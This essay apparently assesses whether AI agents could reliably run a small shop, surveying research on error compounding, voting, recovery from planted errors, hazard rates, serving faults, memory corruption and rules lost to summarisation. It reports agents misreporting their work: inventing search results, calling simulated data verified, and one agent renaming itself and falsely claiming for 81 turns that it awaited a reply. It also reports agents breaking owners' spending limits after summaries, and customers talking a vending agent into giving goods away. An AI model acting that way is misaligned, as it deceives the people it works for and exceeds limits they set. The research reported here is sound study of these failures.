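However, voting works only if each part's chance of failure is below a threshold, which is 1/6 for parts with three inputs, according to *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009). Above that threshold, the parts add errors faster than voting removes them. When the chance of failure is below it, a designer can reduce errors further by carrying each signal on a bundle of lines. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) reports that the chance of error can fall towards zero with enough redundancy.

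Gács (1986) points out that stored information decays in a machine with unreliable parts unless the machine actively maintains it. An agent's notes pose a similar problem, since a stock count that was right in March may be wrong by June even if nobody has changed the file.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues at the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT services company, and the University of Texas at Austin built MAKER, a system that applies voting to language models. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER had to get every one right.

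Each call to the model handles a single move. The model receives the rules, a method to follow, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the position it leads to. The software throws out any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers tend to come from confused reasoning. It keeps asking for answers to the same step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer (the worst case), then

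P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of getting all *s* steps of a task right is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power *s*. If each vote has a probability *p* of 99% of being right, a required margin of one vote gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the right answer, and each extra vote in the margin multiplies those odds by 99.

| Margin of votes (*k*) | Chance of a wrong step, with *p* = 99% | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
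|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long costs only slightly more than ten times as much. Accuracy matters more. For a 95% chance of solving the puzzle, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a margin of eight and about 10 votes per step, while one that is right 60% of the time needs a margin of 42 and about 210 votes. Giving each agent a larger job also raises the cost. With *p* at 99%, having each agent plan 1,000 moves before a vote would multiply the cost by more than 10,000, because two long answers would rarely match exactly.

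For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that got roughly one short answer in 1,000 wrong, and set the voting margin at three. The system generated more than three million answers and, they report, made every move correctly. This was only one run, but it is stronger evidence than a single success would otherwise be, because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round of voting, as the theory predicts.

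If voting worked as well in a shop, requiring a margin of two votes before every action would raise the chance of getting through 10,000 steps without an unrecoverable error from 37% to 99% in the repair model. This assumes a 1% error rate and independent errors.

### When copies make the same mistake

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that if any wrong answer is more likely, adding voters makes the group almost certain to get the question wrong. A few steps like this can make a long task fail. If one step in 10,000 were like this, MAKER's task would have included about 105 of them, and MAKER would almost certainly have failed.

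It came close on step 10,241, which took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistakes the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. They found other steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, and there were more of these than independent errors would produce. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of them. They suggest rewording the question or using different models to make the remaining errors more independent.

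Copies of a model err together because they share their training and often their instructions, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains. This also affects numerical estimates, such as a forecast of next month's sales. If the errors of *N* forecasts have a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the random error as much as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasts would. With ρ at 0.5, averaging forecasts from a hundred copies reduces it about as much as averaging two independent forecasts. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the forecasts share.

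Checking against outside evidence can avoid this problem. *DIANOIA* (2026) finds that reviewing answers helps most when a program can fully test them, and helps little when there is no external check. A manager's decisions vary widely in how fully they can be checked.

### Which management work divides into checkable steps

Reordering stock divides fairly well into setting a target for each product and ordering enough to meet it. Once someone has set the target, the agent subtracts from it the stock on the shelf and on its way, and a program can check the arithmetic, the supplier, the price and the cash left in the account. The target is harder to check, because it depends on a forecast that may take weeks to prove right or wrong.

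Similarly, a program can confirm that a rota covers the opening hours, fits each person's availability and allows the legally required rest, but not that the staff will think it is fair.

Invoicing looks even more suitable, since an invoice should match an order and a delivery. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) tested one part of it, working out the value-added tax on sales between countries. The job has five steps, from classifying the goods to deciding whether the seller or the buyer accounts for the tax. On 40 invented cases, each repeated five times, a single worker agent doing all the steps was right 72% of the time, and five workers doing one step each were right 77%. Two arrangements in between reached 83%, though the trial was too small to show that they were better than the five-way split.

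Santos then inserted one false record in the correct format. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, and it fell most in those that divided the work most finely. Checks on length and format, like MAKER's, wouldn't have caught that record, so a system that divides the work also needs something to compare each result with the original documents. A conventional program that applied the tax rules produced the test's answer key. Where such a program can handle a whole step, the shop may need a language model only to read the invoice.

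Choosing a strategy can't be divided up this way. A program can check the sums in a plan to move the shop upmarket, but the owner may wait a year for the result and can't rerun that year with the old plan. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (carrying out a plan) from insight (coming up with one), and their main experiment gave every agent the plan in advance. They have begun to let agents divide up a problem themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication also has answers that anyone can check. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) foresees such agents working across hospitals, factories and government systems, but acknowledges that MAKER "focuses on flawless execution of a known plan".

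Agents could debate a strategy instead of voting on it, but the main model in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which analyses how cross-checking keeps errors down, does not cover open debate. The paper excludes it because the messages can be "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong".

Judging a person is at least as hard. An agent can check whether a shop assistant arrived late on four days, and several copies can vote on what the time sheets show, but the time sheets don't show whether the assistant is careless, unwell or about to improve. If ten copies recommend dismissal, they may all be making the same mistaken inference from the same incomplete record. If the owner then dismisses the assistant, the owner will never see how the assistant would have done.

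## Whether AI agents recover from their own mistakes

In the repair model, the outcome depends mainly on *r*, the chance that an agent fixes an open error at a given step. The best evidence about *r* comes from experiments in which researchers plant a mistake in a task much simpler than running a shop and observe how the AI responds.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Any mistake is therefore a mistake in carrying out a known procedure.

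The models tested came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and answered directly, without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family got the first addition right almost every time. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

One reason is that the models made new mistakes more often as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, and accuracy on each turn still fell.

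This could have happened because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which they controlled the share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, which is an effect of length. Accuracy on turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They explain it much as Razied explained the chess commentary, by saying that training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation, and another wrong sum is a likely continuation of a page of wrong sums.

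Larger models kept going for many more turns. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate on turn 100 when their history contained no errors. But errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, so larger size did not help with self-conditioning.

Reasoning before answering did help. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without it, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 at least 80% of the time. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected any, that would be at most about one error in 9,750 additions.

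Self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for shop agents than the first results suggest, because today's leading models reason before they act. But the reasoning models' written thoughts didn't refer to their earlier answers, which may be why those answers did no harm. A shop agent can't ignore its past actions, because its earlier orders affect what it has in stock. Showing the model only its most recent turns also worked in the adding task, which needs only the latest total, but a shop agent limited this way would lose the terms it agreed with a supplier a month ago.

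When told to recheck their work, Gemma3 models did better at first but ran out of context sooner because the checks took up so much text. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly, although voting worked well for MAKER. This may be because MAKER's voters saw only the previous move and the current position, while these voters all read the same long history.

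Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of agents that had failed at more realistic tasks. They judged that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. These figures are rough, since people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was wrong.

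### A planted error and an outside reminder

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports a related experiment on Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning. The model processes 400 ledger records one at a time. For each record, it writes how many it has processed so far, copies a code, adds two numbers and indicates whether the code has appeared before.

The counter was right in all 8,000 steps of the first 20 runs, but errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. Part of that rise comes from the test's design, because a code can reappear after 300 records only late in a run, and repeats after short gaps were no harder to spot later on. But the model also mistook new codes for old ones more often, once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards.

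Serval then introduced an error shortly after step 100 by having the software add 10 to the counter in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still off by 10 when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. If the model had an independent chance *r* of repairing the error at each of the first 16 steps, the absence of any repair in 20 runs would put *r* below about 1%. In a second set of 20 runs, the software placed a reminder of the true count before every later message, and the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

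Applied to these results with an error rate of 1%, the repair model predicts that an agent with no reminder would eventually spend more than half its time in error, compared with about 2% for an agent that repaired half its open errors at each step.

The reminder came from a program that always had the right answer. A shop has a similar check on its cash, since the bank's balance doesn't depend on the agent's notes. But no program has the right answer to whether a shop should sell three products or 47, which Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong for most of a simulated year.

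Extra text can also cause errors. A block of irrelevant prose before each record made the counter fail in all 20 runs. Repeating the task's rules before each record was no safer, because every run then contained a mistake about a repeated code within the first 25 steps. Qwen3-8B is a small model, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about leading models, but a harness designer can't assume that repeating the instructions is harmless.

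### Evidence that the agents had and didn't use

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied agents' own mistakes rather than planted errors. They examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents share a task, and traced each failure to the earliest fault that led to it.

In the 88 runs where the timing could be measured, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the bad final output typically followed after a further 67% of the run. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first error was in an agent's plan or beliefs. The most common faults, 42% of the total, were poor decisions by agents that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run.

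In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had received the evidence and didn't act on it. Most of these agents never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

In 29 runs (31%), an agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem. None of the responses fully removed the error, although four removed part of it. Usually the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so they ended up in the same loop. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues judge that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs.

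In another set of tests, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues' method almost guaranteed their finding that no response removed the error, so the finding is weaker evidence than it seems that agents don't repair their mistakes. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. If an agent had fully repaired a fault, they would have recorded another one instead. This appears to have happened in most of the 11 runs where the recorded fault came later than the step that human reviewers had called decisive. In those runs, the earlier step was a real mistake that the agents later repaired.

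The study also sampled only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice a mistake, fix it and succeed. The agents didn't cause every failure. In just over half of the 29 runs by one system, Magentic-One, the harness produced the final answer. A search of that system's raw records traced such endings to a content filter that had cut the agents off. Nearly all the tasks involved answering questions, with no customers or stock to manage, and in 92 of the runs, no action changed anything outside the agents' workspace.

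Claude, a language model, did the annotation. In 59% of the runs where both Claude and human reviewers chose a fault, their choices were within one step of each other, though they were answering slightly different questions. Wang and colleagues don't report checking Claude's other judgments against a human annotator's.

The most useful finding for a shop owner is still that the agents left evidence unused. An agent running a shop regularly receives facts that could expose its mistakes, including refunds, complaints and the bank balance. If it treats them as these agents did, giving it more facts will raise *r* very little unless something makes it revise the belief behind the mistake.

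### Where longer tasks break down

The study of failed runs does not show how often agents fail, or how that changes with task length. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the length of tasks in four areas. They lengthened database and computer administration tasks by inserting necessary steps, and website and simulated robot tasks by joining several into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

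Success held steady or fell slowly over the first few additions, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for database and administration tasks. The robot's success fell steeply with even small additions. Once success collapsed, the gap between stronger and weaker models mostly narrowed.

If errors were independent, the success rate would fall most at the start. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each subtask would complete the first 90% of the time, the first two 81%, the first three 73% and all four 66%. A slow decline followed by a sharp one suggests instead that later subtasks fail more often than earlier ones. Earlier errors could cause this, but so could forgotten instructions or the extra work of keeping several goals in mind, and the success curves alone don't show which explanation is right.

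Wang, Bai and colleagues tried to separate them by having a language model assign causes to the failed runs. Prominent causes included planning errors, memory limits, and instructions that the agent overlooked even though they were still in its context. On 40 runs, the model agreed closely with one human annotator (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Two human experts agreed with each other less closely, with a kappa of 0.61, so people can reasonably disagree about which category a failure belongs in.

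These results can't show how many steps a shop agent can take before it fails, because the breaking point differed so much between areas. The strict scoring also counted a run as a failure if the agent didn't complete the whole combined task, whereas a shop that fails to reorder one product can still sell the rest.

### Whether the risk rises or falls during a task

METR's results cover many more models and tasks. In principle, they could show whether an agent's hazard rate, the chance that it fails at a given point if it hasn't failed already, rises or falls as it works. The rate should rise if mistakes compound, and fall if the agent recovers from early trouble and then works more reliably.

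Ord's model assumes a constant hazard rate, which implies that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates for three Anthropic models. Its last column gives the shape *k* of the Weibull curve, a standard generalisation of Ord's model, that passes through both of METR's estimates for each model. A shape of 1 means the hazard rate is constant, and a lower value means it appears to fall as tasks get longer.

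| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Shape *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | any | any | 32% | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% | 0.48 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | at most 19% | at most 0.69 |

The 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its confidence interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, would give a ratio of 25%. Claude Mythos is the last model on METR's plot, which ended in May 2026 according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable. The newest results fit a constant hazard rate worse than the early ones did, though the two most recent ratios are rough.

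Hamilton's full analysis, which persuaded Ord to drop his assumption of a constant rate, put *k* at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. People would therefore do better than agents with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a *k* closer to the human value because its 80% horizon was unusually low, but the estimate was close to other agents'. This puzzled him, and he tentatively attributed it to noisy data.

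For a business that needs 99% reliability, the choice of curve matters more than the points above. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that under the Weibull curve, the tasks AI can complete with 99% reliability are only one-twentieth as long as under METR's.

A low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon doesn't show that the hazard rate falls while an agent is working. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks suit the agent and have a half-life of 100 hours, while the other half don't and have a half-life of one hour. The agent's 50% horizon would be about 4 hours 54 minutes and its 80% horizon about 43 minutes, a ratio of 15%. The agent fails most of the unsuitable tasks longer than an hour, so its successes on longer tasks come mainly from the suitable ones. The average hazard rate therefore seems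 to fall as tasks get longer, even though it stays constant within each task.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever a METR curve has an 80% horizon no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, some mixture of constant hazard rates produces exactly the same curve. So does some mixture in which the hazard rate rises within every task. These curves therefore can't establish Ord's revised view that agents' hazard rates fall as a task goes on.

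Repeated attempts at the same task contain further information. If a task has a constant hazard rate λ and length *t*, the chance of succeeding once is e^(−λt), and the chance of succeeding twice in a row is e^(−2λt). That is also the chance of succeeding once on a similar task twice as long. This holds for every value of λ, so it survives any mixture of easy and hard tasks:

P(two successes at length *t*) = P(one success at length 2*t*)

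The equivalent task is less than twice as long if the hazard rate rises within tasks, and more than twice as long if it falls.

Among the strongest models in METR's newer dataset, Zhao found that the median equivalent task was only about 1.4 times as long, which points to a rising hazard rate. In the older dataset, the rise was statistically clear for all five of the strongest models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to avoid faults that runs launched together might share. In the newer dataset, it was clear for three of the five models that allowed this comparison. None of the main analyses found a clear fall in the hazard rate for any model.

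This is the most direct evidence in METR's data that errors compound, but it isn't strong. When Zhao used only the newer tasks for which people's times had been measured rather than estimated, the rise was no longer clear for any of the ten strongest models. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. Even a real rise could mean either that the agent's mistakes build on each other or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an AI. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to tell which explanation is right, and Zhao suggests also planting errors in it.

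### Sound runs and derailed runs

In their survey, Chen and colleagues conclude that independent compounding, in which every step carries the same independent risk of error, is a "useful null model", a baseline for comparing results, but that no one has confirmed it as a law. They read the evidence as showing that a run tends either to stay sound or to go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet predict which. They cite coding agents that showed warning signs before they failed, which wouldn't happen if the risk were the same at every step, and a simulated vending business in which every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered.

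That is little evidence for a general claim, as Chen and colleagues partly concede when they say that no tested theory unites these findings. Some of the apparent difference between runs may come from differences between tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, which looked at sets of repeated attempts by one AI at one task. In 83% of the sets, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. If an AI fails because of the task, a business owner can find this out by testing the AI on that task.

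An agent that succeeds in some runs of a task and fails in others is harder to deal with, because a successful trial doesn't rule out a disastrous repeat. GPT-5.6 Sol looks like such an agent, with one very profitable run and two bankruptcies in CEO-BENCH, but three runs are too few to establish a pattern.

An average repair rate can hide such a split. Suppose an agent with a 1% error rate runs ten shops. In nine of them it repairs 20% of its open errors at each step, but in the tenth it never repairs its first error. Over a long enough period, the shops would be in error about 14% of the time on average, the same as if the agent had a repair rate of 6% in every shop. But nine of the shops would be in error less than 5% of the time, while the tenth would be in error permanently after its first error.

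## Whether the system and its inputs stay the same

An agent's weights determine how it tends to respond to a given input. Even if the weights stay fixed, the inputs, the exact way a computer processes them, and much of the rest of the system can change.

| Part | How it changes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only when someone retrains or replaces the model | Usually the provider |
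| Choice of each token | At random, with fixed odds | Whoever sets the sampling options |
| Serving software, which runs the model | Updates and faults | The provider |
| Harness, tools and standing instructions | Updates and faults | The owner or a software supplier |
| Context and notes | At every step | Mostly the agent |
| Customers, suppliers and competitors | All the time | Nobody in the shop |

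Random choice at fixed odds leaves the error rate unchanged, but the other changes can raise it.

### Same weights, different answers

Even when a user turns off random choice by having the software always pick the most probable token, the same question usually doesn't get the same answer every time. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

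The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects that order, so each user's answer depends slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the new method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

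This variation makes faults harder to investigate, since a developer who reruns a bad order may not see the same mistake again. There is no reason to expect the variation to make an agent steadily worse.

Faults in the software that serves a model can make its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer contexts, and the answers were worse as a result. A routine change in how the company distributed work among servers raised that share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes excluded the most probable token.

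The misrouting affected users unevenly, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to return to it. One shop agent could have received a long series of poor answers while another received none, a difference that a test of average quality could easily miss.

Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, although users had been complaining since the start of the month. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Small faults are also hard to detect statistically. If the normal error rate is 2% and half of all misrouted requests go wrong, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the error rate to only 2.4%. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would need almost 9,000 cases for an 80% chance of noticing that increase. Misrouting 16% of requests would raise the error rate to nearly 10%, and an alarm triggered by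 three or more errors in 40 cases would catch it about three times in four.

### Changing the harness or the model

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got worse, though neither the model nor the software serving it was at fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the decline to three changes in the surrounding product. One, on March 4, reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster, and the company reversed it in April after complaints. Another, on March 26, was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug cleared it on every later turn too, so the agent kept working with little record of why it had done what it did. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test.

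The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but performance later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. An owner who called the model directly from a separate harness would have avoided all three problems, but one who used Anthropic's toolkit for building agents might not have.

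Replacing the model changes the weights. Some owners choose to do this, as Andon Labs plans to with Luna, but owners who rent a model may have to, because providers withdraw old versions. Anthropic says that each model behaves slightly differently and that it adjusts its harness before each release. It added the instruction about short answers because Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor.

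A better model can bring new errors. Suppose the old model got 20 of 1,000 sample invoices wrong and the new one gets 10 wrong, but 8 of those are invoices that the old model handled correctly. The upgrade has halved the error rate, but most of the new model's errors are on the kinds of invoices that the owner had learned not to check.

### When a wrong note becomes a fact

An agent's notes affect its behaviour much as its instructions do, and the agent keeps rewriting its notes. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers altered records in agents' memories. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the altered records remained. The alterations raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points compared with harmless edits, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record.

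An altered record did more damage when the agent had no other evidence. The increase was 68 points in that case, but 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. A shop that keeps its original invoices therefore has some protection against an incorrect note about them. Without help, the model found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases. When told that the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step, because the record seemed to support the answer.

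Notes can also change without anyone tampering with them. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that as agents repeatedly rewrote their memories, they increasingly changed the dates of events and whether something was recorded as planned, uncertain or done. In a shop, "the supplier hopes to deliver on Friday" could become "the supplier delivered on Friday". A distorted memory raised later failures by 84 to 93 points compared with a correct one. But removing a memory needed to answer the question raised them by 93 to nearly 100 points, so deleting every doubtful note isn't safe.

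The effect of a wrong note may fade. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted errors in 144 conversations with small language models. The errors generally mattered less as the conversation went on, though they lasted longer if they entered the model's memory than if they only influenced the user's next question. Correcting the memory removed 70% of the remaining error, and correcting the user's follow-up questions as well removed 98%. Similarly, a shop owner who corrects a wrong stock figure should also look for orders the agent has already placed because of it.

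General lessons can be harder to remove than single facts. Suppose an agent records in its notes that customers won't pay more than $20, and stops stocking anything more expensive. Its later sales records will contain no sale above $20, so it may draw the same conclusion when it next reviews them, even if the original note has been deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

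One study compared agents that wrote guidance for one task and then discarded it with agents that stored it for later. The models' weights stayed fixed. Discarding the guidance gave better results in all four comparisons, with success rates of 96% against 93% in the closest and 55% against 27% in the widest. Stored guidance was still better than none. Across nine settings, agents that stored only guidance succeeded 49% of the time on average, compared with 41% for a standard agent without it and 54% for agents that stored only the raw records of past tasks. The study found patterns consistent with agents repeating earlier errors, but it didn't show that errors must keep growing.

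Even an accurate note can cause trouble if the agent applies it too widely. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as cost-consciousness or impatience in agents' memories, then gave the agents tasks unrelated to them. All eight models chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers refined the scenarios to expose this fault, so it is probably rarer in ordinary work. An owner who asks for cheap packaging should still check that the agent hasn't also bought the cheapest insurance.

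### When a summary drops a rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested what happens to an owner's rules when the harness summarises a long history. Seven models received rules such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emailing people outside the company, did routine work, and then received a request that the rule forbade. With the whole history in context, no model broke a rule. After one round of summarising, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, with rates of 0% for GLM-5.1 and 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Without any rule, the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so a single summary removed nearly two-thirds of the rules' effect.

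Leaving the rule out of the summary caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when he put the rule back into the same summary. The violation rate also depended heavily on which model had written the summary. In a smaller test, GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's.

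Summarising raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by only 6. Models learn general norms in training, but a shop's limits on discounts and payments exist only in the text the agent reads. Violations rose to 78% after four rounds of summarising.

These rates come from very short summaries and from requests designed to test the rule, so they don't show how often a shop agent would break one. With 300-word summaries, the violation rate was 7%. When the harness kept the rule outside the summary and reinserted it word for word each time, which took about 47 tokens, violations returned to 0%. In a separate test, agents with this protection still completed 99% of the actions they were allowed to take. Someone has to identify the rule first, though. Luna itself wrote the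 staff policy that it later forgot, so a harness that protects only the owner's instructions wouldn't have preserved it.

### When the business changes around the agent

An agent's overall error rate depends on the mix of cases it handles, so the rate can rise even if the agent handles each kind of case as well as before. Suppose an agent gets wrong 1% of routine orders and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If the business's main supplier closes and unfamiliar orders rise from 2% to 15% of the total, the agent's error rate rises from 1.4% to almost 4%.

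Some changes also alter which decision is right. A price that worked in June may be too high after a competitor opens next door in July. CEO-BENCH examined a competitor's influence by running its simulation without one. Demand can shift with the season or the news, and a supplier can raise its minimum order.

An agent may receive new information and still act on the old. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls this state drift and reports it in several tests where the update was in the agent's context. It is hard to say how common this is, because judges from different model families agreed only weakly on which failures qualified. In a manual review of 75 errors, *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) likewise found that agents often retrieved a user's old preferences and didn't apply recent changes.

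Customers can learn what the agent will concede, as journalists did when they talked a vending agent into giving goods away. Fixed weights are a disadvantage here. If an agent grants an undeserved discount in 5% of conversations and keeps no record of earlier requests, a customer who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it at least once. A human assistant would probably become suspicious long before then.

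Customers can also tell each other about such a weakness. Suppose 2% of customers ask for refunds they aren't owed, and the agent agrees to 30% of these requests. If all orders cost the same, the shop loses 0.6% of its sales revenue. If 20% of customers start asking, it loses 6%, which would turn a 5% profit margin into a loss. The agent still responds to each request the same way, so repeating last month's tests wouldn't reveal the problem.

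### How much a trial without failures can prove

If a system has the same independent chance *p* of a serious failure each week, it gets through *n* weeks with probability (1 − p)^n. After a trial with no failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

After 300 failure-free weeks, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% a week. A system with that failure rate would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.99^52) of failing at least once in a year.

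| Trial weeks without a failure | 95% upper bound per week | Chance of a failure within a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 5.6% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The bound is cautious, and the real risk may be far lower. After 300 weeks without a failure, someone who initially considered every weekly failure rate equally likely would put the chance of a failure in the next year at 15%. That is still high for a shopkeeper who can't afford to lose the business.

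Running 300 copies for one week each would be quick, but it would test only the first week, when the agent has few notes to misread and little history to summarise. Running six shops for 50 weeks each would test the effect of old notes, but all six would experience the same year's economy.

The calculation also applies to next year only if next year's weeks resemble those in the trial. If the chance of failure were 0.1% in an ordinary week but 10% in a week when a major supplier collapses, one such week a year would raise the annual risk from 5% to 14%. A trial without a collapse would leave most of that risk untested. Testers can simulate a supplier's collapse, but only if they think of it beforehand.

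### Many businesses using one model

Firms that use the same model share its blind spots. Researchers call widespread reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared method of scoring options can look best to each firm and still leave society worse off, because the firms make the same mistakes.

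Suppose 100 shops each have a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same week is below one in a million. If half of each shop's risk instead comes from a shared fault that hits all of them at once, all 100 will fail together about once every four years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so the shared fault makes little difference to the owner of one shop, but it matters a lot to an insurer or to a supplier that sells to all 100.

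Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

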